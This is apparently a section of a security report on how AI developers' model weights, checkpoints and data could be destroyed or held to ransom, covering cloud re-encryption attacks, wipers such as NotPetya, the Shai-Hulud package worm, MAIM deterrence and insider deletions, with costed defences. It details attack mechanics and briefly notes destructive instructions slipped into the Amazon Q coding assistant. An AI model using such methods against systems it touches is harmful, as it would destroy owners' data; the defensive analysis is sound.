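Encrypted model files can be restored from a backup like any other file, and ENCFORGE's design leaves the attacker able to decrypt them. Clark's claim that encrypted model artifacts, unlike the usual targets of ransomware, "cannot be restored after they are wiped" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Clark also recommends keeping offline or unchangeable copies of production models, which would be pointless if nobody could restore them.

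Clark makes a better argument for the statement, pointing out that a company may have done weeks or months of training, fine-tuning and data preparation since its last copy. This is a problem for a model still in development, but a finished model doesn't change, so one copy made on the day of release stays complete for as long as the company uses the model. The companies most at risk are those that never made that copy, perhaps because the files were large or someone assumed they could retrain.

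For those companies, Sysdig's figure of $75,000 to $500,000 per fine-tuned model would cover several training runs at current cloud prices and the engineers' time. Sysdig sells security software and does not publish its calculation, so the range is best treated as a vendor's rough figure. It is believable for a business that adapts an existing model, since half of the lower figure would rent 64 GPUs for about nine days at the $2.74 per GPU-hour used earlier. The range does not apply to frontier models.

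The estimate is for one model, and Clark notes that companies often keep several variants on the same storage. Five variants would cost between $375,000 and $2.5 million at the quoted rates, though probably less because they would share data and engineering work. If the training data was on the same machine, the company would have to reconstruct that data before retraining.

### Salvaging partly encrypted weights

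Partial encryption leaves most of each large file readable. No published analysis of ENCFORGE covers whether a victim could use the unencrypted data, so the following is inference from how the files and ciphers work.

A SafeTensors file begins with a short index that lists each block of weights, its dimensions and its position. The rest of the file is plain numbers. If ransomware encrypted only the beginning, an engineer could probably rebuild the index from the model's code or copy it from another checkpoint of the same model, and lose few weights or none.

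Scattered encryption does more damage. With a tenth of the file encrypted, the example model would lose 200 billion of its 2 trillion parameters. The victim could find the gaps because encrypted bytes look uniformly random and ordinary weights do not, though heavily compressed weights would be harder to tell from encrypted data. The victim could then fill the gaps from an older checkpoint or, for a fine-tuned model, from the public model it started from, since fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. This would work better than filling them with zeros, which would probably ruin the model's answers. Some further training might then repair the mismatch between the replacement weights and the surviving ones. The repaired model would differ from the original, but for a company without a backup, repair could be much cheaper than starting again.

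A mistake in the malware could also help victims recover files. Clark says in one place that ENCFORGE uses one AES key for the whole run and in another that it uses a separate key for each file. If it uses one key, it must start the counter at a different value for every file. Otherwise it would combine every file with the same stream of bytes. A victim with an intact copy of one encrypted file, such as a model downloaded from a public site, could then work out the stream and use it to decrypt the same positions in the other files. Competent malware developers avoid this error, and Clark does not report whether ENCFORGE contains it.

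Small files are the least likely to be salvageable because ransomware often encrypts them whole, which takes almost no time. They include human feedback data, training code and LoRA adapters.

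## Ransom and deletion attacks on cloud storage and data warehouses

ENCFORGE has to run on a machine that can open the victim's files, but an attacker who targets cloud storage doesn't need to run anything on the victim's machines. Customers manage that storage through web commands, and the provider carries out any command that arrives with valid credentials. Engineers use these commands every day to copy datasets, change encryption settings and delete old checkpoints, and an intruder with the same credentials can use them to steal, lock or erase the data.

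Such an attack involves no malicious program for antivirus software to find, and often the only trace is a list of ordinary-looking requests in the provider's activity log. The provider's own machines do the copying and encrypting, so the attacker needs little computing power of their own. Data warehouses, which are hosted databases for analysing very large tables, have the same weakness. An AI developer might keep customer records, logged prompts or labelled examples in one.

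The damage an intruder can do depends on what the stolen credentials give access to. A training job's credentials may reach only a single bucket, while an administrator's may reach every file the company stores, the backups, and the rules that protect them.

### Re-encryption with a key the provider does not keep

Amazon S3 is a cloud storage service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes attacks on S3 by a criminal known as Codefinger, who used AWS access keys that their owners had exposed publicly or otherwise lost control of. Programs use these keys as credentials, and many of the keys work until someone cancels them.

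AWS usually manages the keys that encrypt files in S3 and decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it. With an option called SSE-C, the customer instead sends its own AES-256 key with each request, and AWS discards the key after using it. AWS logs only a fingerprint of the key, which can't be used to recover it. The option exists for customers who don't want AWS to hold their keys, but an extortionist can also use it to encrypt a victim's files with a key that neither the victim nor AWS has.

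Codefinger generated an encryption key, had S3 encrypt the victim's files with it, and kept the only copy of the key. The key never has to be on the victim's machine, so the attack doesn't need the public-key step of ordinary ransomware. Codefinger then set S3's automatic clean-up rules to delete the files within seven days. A note in each folder gave a Bitcoin address and warned that any change to the account's permissions or files would end negotiations. Changing the clean-up rules requires a separate permission from reading and writing files, so the stolen access keys probably had more permissions than their owners' programs needed.

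Halcyon knew of two victims. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* reports a broader rise in such activity and says the company's automatic defences stopped a high percentage of the attempts. Neither company published the number of attempts, the sums demanded or whether anyone paid.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) noted that victims could restore their files if they had turned on versioning, an optional S3 feature that keeps the old copy of a file when someone overwrites it. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, therefore overstated the problem when it wrote that victims had no known way to recover their data without paying. *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware*, by the security company Trend Micro, lists missing versioning among the features that attackers look for in a bucket.

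Credentials that expire would have been the best protection. AWS traces these attacks, and a large share of other security incidents, to stolen long-term keys and advises customers not to create such keys. Blocking SSE-C would have prevented the re-encryption, but a thief with the same permissions could have copied and deleted the files. Trend Micro reports that a group called Bling Libra did this to S3 customers in 2024.

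AWS began blocking encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C) by default in April 2026 (*Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice*, 2026). The change covers new buckets, but it covers existing buckets only in accounts that held no SSE-C files. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can turn SSE-C back on, so the default does little against a stolen administrator account. It does protect a bucket when the thief holds only a program's key that lacks this permission.

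Trend Micro also described two ways to get a similar result through AWS's separate key service, using keys that originate outside AWS, but it had not seen either in a real attack. It thought criminals were unlikely to use an ordinary key from that service, because AWS waits at least seven days before deleting one, and AWS support staff might recover the key in that time.

### Copying data, then deleting it and its backups

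Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that attacked American school districts with conventional ransomware in 2021. Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack in which the group used no ransomware. The target was a large company with several subsidiaries and much of its data in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

The intruders already controlled part of the company's office network. They tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users but failed because the accounts required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. They then moved through the network to systems connected to another of the company's cloud directories. There they found a program's account that had the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the directory. Nobody had registered a second factor for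 it.

The company automatically copied office passwords to the cloud, so the intruders reset this account's password on the office network and waited for the change to reach Azure. When they signed in, they had to register a second factor, and they registered their own. Another rule allowed sign-ins only from certain company machines, so they tried one after another until they found one that qualified.

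From there the intruders needed only standard Azure commands. They made themselves owners of all the company's Azure subscriptions, made closed storage accounts accessible from the internet and copied the data out with Microsoft's copying tool. They then deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots, restore points and backup containers.

Some deletions failed because the company had set locks and immutability policies, which are rules against changing or deleting stored data. The intruders removed many of these protections and continued deleting data. Azure administrators can remove an immutability policy until the customer makes it permanent, so the policies that survived were probably permanent. The intruders encrypted the remaining storage with a key they had created in Azure's key service, then deleted the key. This failed too, because Azure lets customers recover a deleted key for 90 days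 by default. Whoever creates a key vault can shorten this period to as little as seven days, so a victim should look for a deleted key at once.

The group sent its demand through Microsoft Teams from an employee account it had taken over. Microsoft does not report how much the group demanded, whether the company paid, or how much data survived. A second login factor on one administrator account would probably have stopped this route into the cloud. Microsoft also advises companies to keep their top administrator accounts separate from the office network, so that an attacker who takes over one does not gain control of the other.

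Code Spaces, which hosted source code for software developers on AWS, suffered this kind of attack in June 2014. An attacker flooded its site with traffic, got into its AWS control panel and left messages demanding a large payment to stop the flood. The company changed its passwords, but the intruder had already created other logins and began deleting data after noticing that the company was trying to regain control. Within about 12 hours Code Spaces had lost most of its data, machine configurations and backups, including those it described as offsite. The company judged that it could not afford to recover and refund its customers, and it shut down.

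Code Spaces had backups, but the attacker could delete them from the same control panel as the live data. A copy in a separate account with different credentials would probably have saved the company. Its case is unusual because the data belonged to its customers, and its business depended on their trust. An AI developer that lost a training run could still sell its existing models.

### Bulk theft from data warehouses

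In 2024 criminals stole data from about 165 customers of Snowflake, a company that hosts data warehouses. They used passwords collected by infostealers, malicious programs that take saved passwords and similar data from infected computers. According to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, traced every incident it handled to a customer's stolen credentials and found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems.

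Criminals had held some of the passwords since 2020, and the owners had never changed them. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for personal activities. The accounts had no multi-factor authentication and no rule limiting sign-ins to known networks, so a stolen password was enough to get in. The thieves could then copy tables with ordinary database queries. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) cites the case as an example of the danger from the trade in stolen credentials.

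The victims included Ticketmaster, the lender LendingTree, the retailer Neiman Marcus and the telephone company AT&T. SC Media's *Ransom demands issued to Snowflake hack victims* reports that the criminals demanded between $300,000 and $5 million from each of up to ten victims. They received more than $2.5 million in total, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, and also offered victims' data for sale on criminal forums.

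The department puts the victim companies' losses at more than $9.5 million. That averages only about $58,000 for each of the 165 companies, so the total may include only losses that investigators could document. It also excludes any harm to the companies' customers, who number at least 100 million.

AT&T paid a hacker $370,000 to delete the stolen records, according to a Wired report cited in *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (Krebs, 2024). After the arrest of Connor Moucka, one of the thieves, an accomplice posted what he claimed were AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris (Krebs on Security, 2026). Before his arrest, Moucka had also threatened at least one victim again.

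Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faces at least two years in prison. His accomplice Cameron Wagenius, a former American soldier, received 70 months (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*). A third man, John Binns, is accused of taking part but will probably not be extradited. Sources told Krebs on Security that he had become a Turkish citizen, and Turkey does not extradite its citizens.

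Multi-factor authentication would have stopped most of these thefts, but Snowflake had let each customer decide whether to require it, and took more than two years to remove that choice. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out the stages. People using the main web interface had to adopt a second factor between September 2025 and January 2026. All remaining users were to follow between August and October 2026, when Snowflake would also stop programs from signing in with passwords. Snowflake had extended the final deadline by two months because customers found the original schedule too complex. Trial accounts, and the reader accounts through which companies share data with outsiders, are exempt.

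### Newer campaigns and the limits of a second factor

Criminals have since found ways around ordinary second factors. *Welcome to BlackFile* (2026), by Larsen, McLellan and colleagues at Google, describes an extortion campaign that begins with phone calls to employees. The attackers place themselves between the employee and the real sign-in system and capture a login that has already passed the second check. They target single sign-on, in which one login opens many of a company's services, which gives them access to a wide range of cloud data. ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* reports similar calls by a group that steals files and internal messages from hosted business applications and uses them for extortion.

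A physical security key resists this technique because it responds only to the genuine site. Microsoft recommends such methods for both employees and outsiders who use critical systems. An AI developer that requires only codes from a phone would be safer than Snowflake's customers were in 2024, but still vulnerable to these callers.

Extortionists also target backups more than they once did. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) lists backup systems among the main targets of financially motivated criminals and recommends keeping an isolated environment for recovery. A later edition of the *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* adds that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers shrank from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Data theft remained a priority for attackers.

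The providers' new defaults mostly close the particular routes attackers had used. AWS turned off an encryption option, Snowflake began to phase out password-only sign-ins, and Microsoft cut the permissions of the accounts that synchronise office networks with its cloud. These changes help customers who never look at their settings. Versioning and deletion locks could limit the damage from many kinds of attack, but S3 customers still have to turn them on themselves.

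### Defences and how they fail

S3 versioning would have kept a readable copy of each file that Codefinger encrypted. This protection fails if the attacker can delete older versions, which requires a separate permission that administrators normally have. An attacker who can edit a bucket's lifecycle rules can also have S3 delete older versions automatically.

Deletion locks vary in strength. On S3, accounts with a special permission can override a lock in "governance mode". In "compliance mode", nobody can remove the lock before a set date, not even the root user (the top-level login of an AWS account), so a company that locks the wrong files must keep paying to store them until then. An attacker with the root login could close the whole account, but AWS normally keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days, and the owner can reopen it during that time.

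Locking a stored file against deletion doesn't protect its encryption key. Companies often encrypt stored files with their own key in the provider's key service. If an attacker deletes that key, every file that depends on it becomes unreadable, including the locked ones. Deletion takes effect only after a waiting period, during which the victim can cancel it if they notice and still control the account. The company could let S3 manage the key, which customers can't delete, or keep its own key in another account.

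Another safeguard is to require a second person to approve any deletion of backups, so that one stolen account isn't enough. This works only if the attacker doesn't also control the approver's account. Storm-0501's Global Administrator account could have reset other users' passwords, so an approver in the same directory might have offered little protection. S3's "MFA Delete" feature is weaker because it requires a one-time code to permanently delete a file version, but not a second person's approval.

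AWS also advises customers to keep copies of critical data in a separate account. Large companies usually group their accounts into one organisation, and the organisation's management account can often access the others. A backup account in the same organisation is safe from an intruder in the training account but perhaps not from one in the management account.

Short-lived credentials expire within minutes or hours, so one that leaked last year no longer works. They don't stop an intruder who controls a machine that keeps receiving new ones, and an employee with the right permissions can misuse them as easily as permanent ones.

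| Defence | If the attacker controls the top-level account | If the attacker can delete encryption keys |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Fails | Fails for versions that use those keys |
| Lock that administrators can remove | Fails | Fails for files that use those keys |
| Lock that nobody can remove early | Holds | The files survive but become unreadable |
| Second approver | Fails if the account can replace the approver | Fails unless key deletion also needs approval |
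| Copy in a separate account | Holds only if the top-level account can't enter it | Holds if the copy uses a different key |
| Short-lived credentials | Fail, because the account can issue new ones | Do not help |

### The example model in a shared bucket

Suppose the developer of the example model keeps everything in one S3 bucket. The bucket holds 304 TB, made up of 4 TB of finished weights, ten full training states of 24 TB each, 59 TB of training text and 1 TB of labelled examples. Every training job can read, write and delete files in it. Many teams would find this convenient, because a job can load its data, save its progress and remove its old checkpoints without help.

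An intruder who takes over one job could copy out the most valuable files first. The weights and labelled examples total 5 TB, which would take a little over an hour to send at 10 gigabits per second, while the whole 304 TB bucket would take nearly three days. If the intruder copied the files straight to another AWS account, they would never cross the developer's own network, so limits on that network's outgoing traffic would not slow the copying. The developer would need storage rules that prevent copying to outside accounts. After copying the files, the intruder could delete everything in the bucket.

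The developer could reduce this risk without buying anything by changing the jobs' permissions. A training job has to read the datasets and write new checkpoints, but it doesn't have to alter the datasets, delete checkpoints or edit the bucket's rules. The developer could move the datasets to a bucket that jobs can only read, and have a separate program with its own credentials delete old checkpoints. With versioning turned on, an intruder in a training job could overwrite checkpoints but not destroy the earlier versions. The intruder could still copy anything the job can read.

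Versioning and ordinary permissions would not stop an intruder with an administrator's account, so the developer would need locks that nobody can remove early. Locking everything could be expensive because a locked checkpoint takes up space until its date passes. If the run saved its state to the bucket every 18 minutes, it would write 80 checkpoints a day, or 1,920 TB. Suppose storage costs $25 per terabyte per month:

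- Locking every checkpoint for a week: 13,440 TB, about $336,000 a month.
- Locking one checkpoint a day for 30 days: 720 TB, about $18,000 a month.
- Locking four checkpoints a day for a week: 672 TB, about $17,000 a month.

Even the most expensive choice costs far less than the $21 million estimated earlier for losing one day of the example run. Four checkpoints a day, each locked for a week, would be a sensible compromise. The developer would lose at most about six hours of work if it discovered the attack within that week. If an intruder secretly damaged new checkpoints for longer, the lock on the last good one would expire and the intruder could delete it. Locking one checkpoint a day for 30 days gives more time to notice, but the developer could lose a full day of training. Combining the two schedules would give the benefits of both for about $35,000 a month.

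Locks would not be enough if the intruder got into the company's top-level account and requested deletion of the key that encrypts the bucket. AWS would wait at least seven days before destroying the key, and the developer would have to regain control of the account in that time. A copy with a different provider, under a separate login and key, would survive even if the developer missed that deadline. The labelled examples, code and logs are small enough to copy there every day. The full training states would take longer, about five hours each at 10 gigabits per second, and every extra copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

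The developer could easily miss an attack on old checkpoints. Training jobs read the datasets constantly, so engineers would probably notice re-encrypted data within minutes. But a checkpoint from last month may go unopened for weeks, and if an attacker used Codefinger's method on it, the seven-day deletion timer could run out before anyone looked. An alert on changes to encryption settings or clean-up rules would catch this sooner, as long as the cloud provider sends its activity log to an account the attacker can't alter.

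## Wipers and destructive malware that spreads by itself

A ransomware crew has to keep a working key, collect payments and answer victims' messages. It also wants decryption to work, because people stop paying a gang that loses keys. A wiper's author can ignore all this, because nobody has to reverse the damage. The program can overwrite files, or encrypt them and discard the key. Wipers are therefore simpler to write than ransomware, and some finish much faster. The table applies common methods to the example model's 24 TB of full training state, at the 5 GB per second assumed earlier.

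| Method | Time for 24 TB | Recovery without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | Seconds to minutes | Sometimes possible until new data fills the space, rarely on solid-state drives |
| Overwrite the files | 80 minutes | None |
| Encrypt the files and discard the key | 80 minutes | None, unless somebody captures the key in time |
| Destroy the file system's index | Seconds | Slow and partial |
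| Delete the key of an encrypted drive | Seconds | None, unless another copy of the key exists |

Destroying the index would work well against a training cluster, because its shared file system splits each checkpoint across many drives and records where the pieces are on a few separate servers. Without that record, engineers would struggle to reassemble a checkpoint.

### How malware spreads by itself

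A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. Many worms use stolen credentials. A Windows computer may keep the login details of recent users in memory. If one of those users is an administrator, a worm that reads the memory can sign in to other machines, copy itself there and start again. Software patches don't stop this, because the login is valid.

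Worms also spread through trusted updates. Most software fetches new versions from its maker and installs them with little checking, so an attacker who controls the maker's update server or publishing account can reach every customer. A firewall does little to stop this because the customer's own computer requests the file.

A worm with an administrator's credentials could probably spread easily through an AI training cluster, because the cluster has thousands of nearly identical machines, usually controlled by a few powerful accounts and automated tools. Their uniformity would also help the owner reinstall the machines afterwards, but it would not help recover any checkpoints the worm destroyed.

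### NotPetya

NotPetya, the costliest wiper so far, used both routes. It struck on June 27, 2017, after attackers took control of M.E.Doc's update system and used it to send customers the malware. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* describes M.E.Doc as the standard accounting package for firms doing business in Ukraine, so foreign companies with a Ukrainian office had it too.

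Once inside a network, NotPetya collected passwords from memory with a version of Mimikatz, a widely available tool, and used them to sign in to other computers. It also exploited Windows flaws to enter computers that lacked the patch Microsoft had released in March. In many companies, every computer could contact every other, so little prevented it from spreading.

On each machine, NotPetya encrypted many documents, waited for up to an hour and restarted the computer. It then displayed a fake disk-repair message while it encrypted the drive's index of files. Finally, it showed a note that demanded $300 in Bitcoin and told victims to email proof of payment with a code from the screen.

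In ordinary ransomware, such a code lets the attacker find or unlock the right key. NotPetya's code was random and unrelated to the key, so the attackers could not have used it to restore the index. The email provider also closed the address the same day. The documents were a partial exception because NotPetya had encrypted their keys with a public key. About a week later, people who apparently held the private key decrypted a test file for journalists and offered the key for 100 bitcoins, then about $250,000. That key would have been little use on a computer whose index was gone.

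The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. Russia denied involvement.

The drug maker Merck lost $870 million to NotPetya, according to Bad.Technology's *NotPetya Wiper Disguised as Ransomware Causes $10 Billion in Global Damage*. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The usual figure of $10 billion for all victims comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Wired. The White House did not publish its calculation, and Merck and Maersk together account for only about 12% of the total, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

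Merck's insurers then argued that their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in 2024. Insurers have since written clearer exclusions for attacks by states, so an AI developer's policy might cover a wiper attack by criminals but not one by a government.

### How Maersk recovered

Andy Powell, who was responsible for Maersk's security, told the Black Hat conference that the company's network failed within seven minutes and that NotPetya did most of its damage within an hour. The losses included the domain controllers, the servers that hold user accounts and control who can sign in to a Windows network. Maersk had many of them around the world, each with a copy of the same data. The company had relied on these copies as its backup, but Bekker (2018) notes that the plan did not allow for an attack that wiped all of them at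 once.

Staff at a recovery centre near London called hundreds of administrators before they found one intact domain controller, in Ghana. A power cut had taken it offline before the attack, and it had stayed disconnected. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried a hard drive to Britain via Nigeria. Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to Business Knowledge's *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown*. Restoring Active Directory alone, the Microsoft service that runs on domain controllers, took nine days, according to Zeus News.

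Like Code Spaces, Maersk had many copies but, apart from that accident, none that the attack could not reach.

### Destructive code in software packages

Most programs, including AI training code, depend on hundreds of free packages that developers download from public registries. The largest registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Attackers who steal a package maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious version, much as the M.E.Doc attackers distributed a malicious update.

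Several attacks in 2025 included destructive code. In July, an outsider slipped instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Amazon said a formatting error kept the instructions from running. A November version of the npm worm Shai-Hulud was built to erase the user's home folder if it could not steal any useful credentials.

The worm returned in May 2026 in attacks by TeamPCP, the group that later offered Mistral's code for sale. JFrog's *Shai-Hulud* counted more than 170 affected npm packages and two on PyPI, with over 200 million downloads a week between them. JFrog, a software security company, describes the npm version as spreading in a loop:

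1. A developer or an automated build system installs a poisoned package.
2. The worm collects credentials, including short-lived ones that exist only in the build system's memory.
3. It looks for other packages that the victim has permission to publish.
4. It adds itself to those packages, raises the version number and publishes them.

The worm also installs a monitor that tests a stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. The token gives access to the owner's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. If the owner cancels the token, the monitor deletes the owner's home folder, as a note left with the stolen data warns. Victims therefore have to isolate the machine and remove the monitor before cancelling the token, although security teams normally cancel stolen credentials first.

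### The payload in the mistralai package

One of the two PyPI packages was mistralai, which programs use to connect to Mistral's models. The poisoned version, 2.4.6, was available for about three hours on May 12, according to Mistral (2026). On Linux, its malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the package, then downloaded a second program named to resemble Transformers, a popular AI library. JFrog at first received only a greeting from TeamPCP instead of that second program, and later received a credential stealer, so some early victims may have received nothing harmful.

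The destructive part runs only under narrow conditions. The malware stops if the system language is Russian or the machine has two or fewer processors, which often indicates a security researcher's test system. Otherwise, it looks for time zones and language settings associated with Israel or Iran. On a matching machine, it has a one-in-six chance of downloading a recording, playing it at full volume and deleting every file it can. *Reverse Engineering the Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Affecting Mistral==2.4.6 (Part 1)* (R4shSec, 2026) identifies the recording as tornado sirens in Chicago and locates the checks in a file called "roulette".

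A one-in-six chance is worse than it sounds for an organisation with several matching machines:

chance of at least one wipe = 1 − (5/6)^n,

where n is the number of machines that run the code once. For four machines the chance is 52%, and for ten it is 84%. But many servers use universal time and English settings wherever they are, so the condition would mostly pick out people's own computers. On those, the deletion could reach any shared storage connected to the machine, including a folder of checkpoints that the user had permission to change.

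*Cyber Brief (May 2026)* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, lists the package under disruption and destruction. It cites Microsoft's analysis but reports no damage. Mistral, JFrog and R4shSec don't describe any erased machines either. Because the exposure was short and the trigger narrow, the payload may never have run outside a test. Mistral traced its part of the incident to one developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure.

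An automatic check on the origin of packages could have caught the malicious mistralai package. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that version 2.4.6 did not appear in the project's code repository and had bypassed its normal release process. The check would have missed many of the npm packages, because the attackers had got into the legitimate release systems and the packages carried genuine proof of origin. JFrog says security tools had flagged every malicious package within 24 hours, so a company that refused any package less than a day old would have avoided them all. JFrog sells a product that enforces such a delay, but the advice is sound as long as the company makes exceptions for urgent security fixes.

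TeamPCP published the worm's source code, so other attackers can now decide what it destroys, and CERT-EU reports that a copycat was using it by May 17. iTnews' *Mini Shai-Hulud worm injects disk wiper into Microsoft Azure PyPI package* describes destructive code in three versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for coordinating long-running jobs.

### Wipers in the war with Iran

In the largest publicly documented wiper attack of 2026, intruders erased computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. The attack took place on March 11, less than two weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A group called Handala claimed responsibility and said it was retaliating for a missile strike on an Iranian school. Krebs on Security (2026) cites a source who said the attackers had used Microsoft Intune, a service that Stryker's IT staff relied on to manage employees'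 laptops and phones. Intune includes a command for remotely wiping lost or stolen devices. According to an employee quoted in the Irish press, the attack also erased personal phones that had company email on them.

Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems in 79 countries, although Stryker's website listed employees in only 61. Kevin Lobo, Stryker's chief executive, later gave a figure of 40,000 laptops, according to Healthcare Dive. Lobo's count covers only laptops, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Handala had good reason to exaggerate.

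Stryker first reported finding no malware. It later said, in *Customer Updates* (2026), that the intruders had hidden their activity with a malicious file that could not spread. The Justice Department called the incident a destructive malware attack and seized four websites that it said Iran's intelligence ministry had used, one of them to claim credit for the attack. If the source's account of Intune is right, antivirus software had little chance of stopping the erasure, as in the attacks on cloud storage.

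By April 9, Stryker was fully operational again, according to MassDevice. The attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results but probably not on the full year. The company's products on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working because they were separate from its office network. An AI developer whose training cluster was similarly separate from its office network would probably keep its checkpoints in an attack like this one. Its engineers might still lose the laptops they use to reach the cluster, along with any work stored only on them.

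Other reports from the war are harder to assess. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the cybersecurity chief of the United Arab Emirates, said in November that Iran had used wipers to cause as much disruption as possible (Al Shouk, 2026, *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict*). In July, Press TV relayed a hacking group's claim that it had destroyed 120TB of Israeli data (*Cyber group says it destroys 120TB of Israeli financial, military data*, 2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so the claim deserves little weight unless the victims confirm it.

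### Who would want to destroy a frontier model

Criminals usually want money, and one who erases a model has nothing left to sell. They can still benefit from threatening destruction. TeamPCP's monitor uses such a threat to discourage victims from cancelling stolen tokens, which keeps the tokens working for longer. The deletion in the mistralai package had no such purpose, and it would have destroyed machines that TeamPCP could have kept stealing from. AI developers therefore can't assume that an intruder who wants money will leave their files alone.

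Governments have a stronger motive, because some may want to keep rivals from gaining AI that automates AI research, as Thiergart and colleagues noted. Stuxnet is a precedent for this kind of sabotage. The worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. It slowed Iran's nuclear programme for a time but didn't stop it. No AI developer has publicly reported that a government erased its models.

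In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that raced far ahead in AI might gain the power to dominate the others, or might lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Rivals would find either outcome intolerable, and they can sabotage AI projects with measures ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. A state that expects such attacks has less reason to race.

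The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would strike first because the other could still destroy it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks, and compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear strategy, which described a danger in order to manage it. That is a fair reply about their intentions, but the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weaker on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a state to detect a dangerous project inside an ordinary-looking data centre and stop it before it succeeds. A state that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

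*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, especially given strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is close. But it argues that sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

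By the earlier estimates, a developer would lose about 37 days if a wiper destroyed every copy of the example run on its last day. If the attacker couldn't reach a copy from the previous day, the loss would be less than two days. A government that wanted to hold a rival back for a year would have to strike repeatedly, or attack chips and power supplies, which take longer to replace than files. It might also prefer to steal the weights before erasing the originals.

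A worm like NotPetya would be a particularly poor way to enforce MAIM. Deterrence depends on a limited attack that the rival can interpret, but NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Stuxnet also infected computers around the world, but it did damage only where it found a specific arrangement of industrial equipment. A state could similarly design a wiper to activate only where it found one developer's file names or cluster settings.

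Developers have good reason to keep backups, even though making cyberattacks less rewarding could, by the reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*, push a determined rival towards physical force. Backups also protect against criminals and accidents, which are far more common than state sabotage, and a rival that could achieve little by erasing files might decide not to attack at all.

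## Insiders who delete infrastructure and data

An employee with the right permissions can destroy a company's files without malware or a stolen password. Security specialists call such people insiders, and the term usually includes former staff whose access still works. An outside attacker has to search for the valuable data and the backups, which an insider may have set up. An insider's commands also look like normal work. The danger rises around a dismissal, when someone may have a grievance and a working login. Limiting how many people can copy weights, as RAND advises, doesn't remove this risk, because a person who can't copy a checkpoint may still be able to delete it.

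### Cisco, First Republic and NCS

Sudhish Ramesh worked on automation at Cisco, the American network equipment company, and resigned in April 2018. On September 24 he got into the Amazon-hosted servers behind WebEx Teams, Cisco's video and messaging service, and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). According to the plea agreement cited in ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, he used his AWS key, which still worked five months after he left.

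More than 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts went down for up to two weeks, according to the Justice Department's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers more than $1 million. Ramesh admitted acting recklessly, and a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a $15,000 fine.

First Republic Bank in San Francisco fired Miklos Brody, a cloud engineer, on March 11, 2020 for violating company policy. He kept his work laptop and used it that evening to enter the bank's network. By the next morning he had deleted code repositories, run a script to erase logs, opened sessions in colleagues' names and left taunts for them in the code. He later told the police that someone had stolen the laptop from his car while he was at the gym, but eventually admitted that this was a lie.

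The Justice Department's *Disgruntled Cloud Engineer Sentenced To Two Years In Prison* says the judge put the damage at $220,621 or more and ordered Brody to pay $529,266 in restitution. It doesn't describe how the bank recovered its code, though copies on other engineers' computers may have helped.

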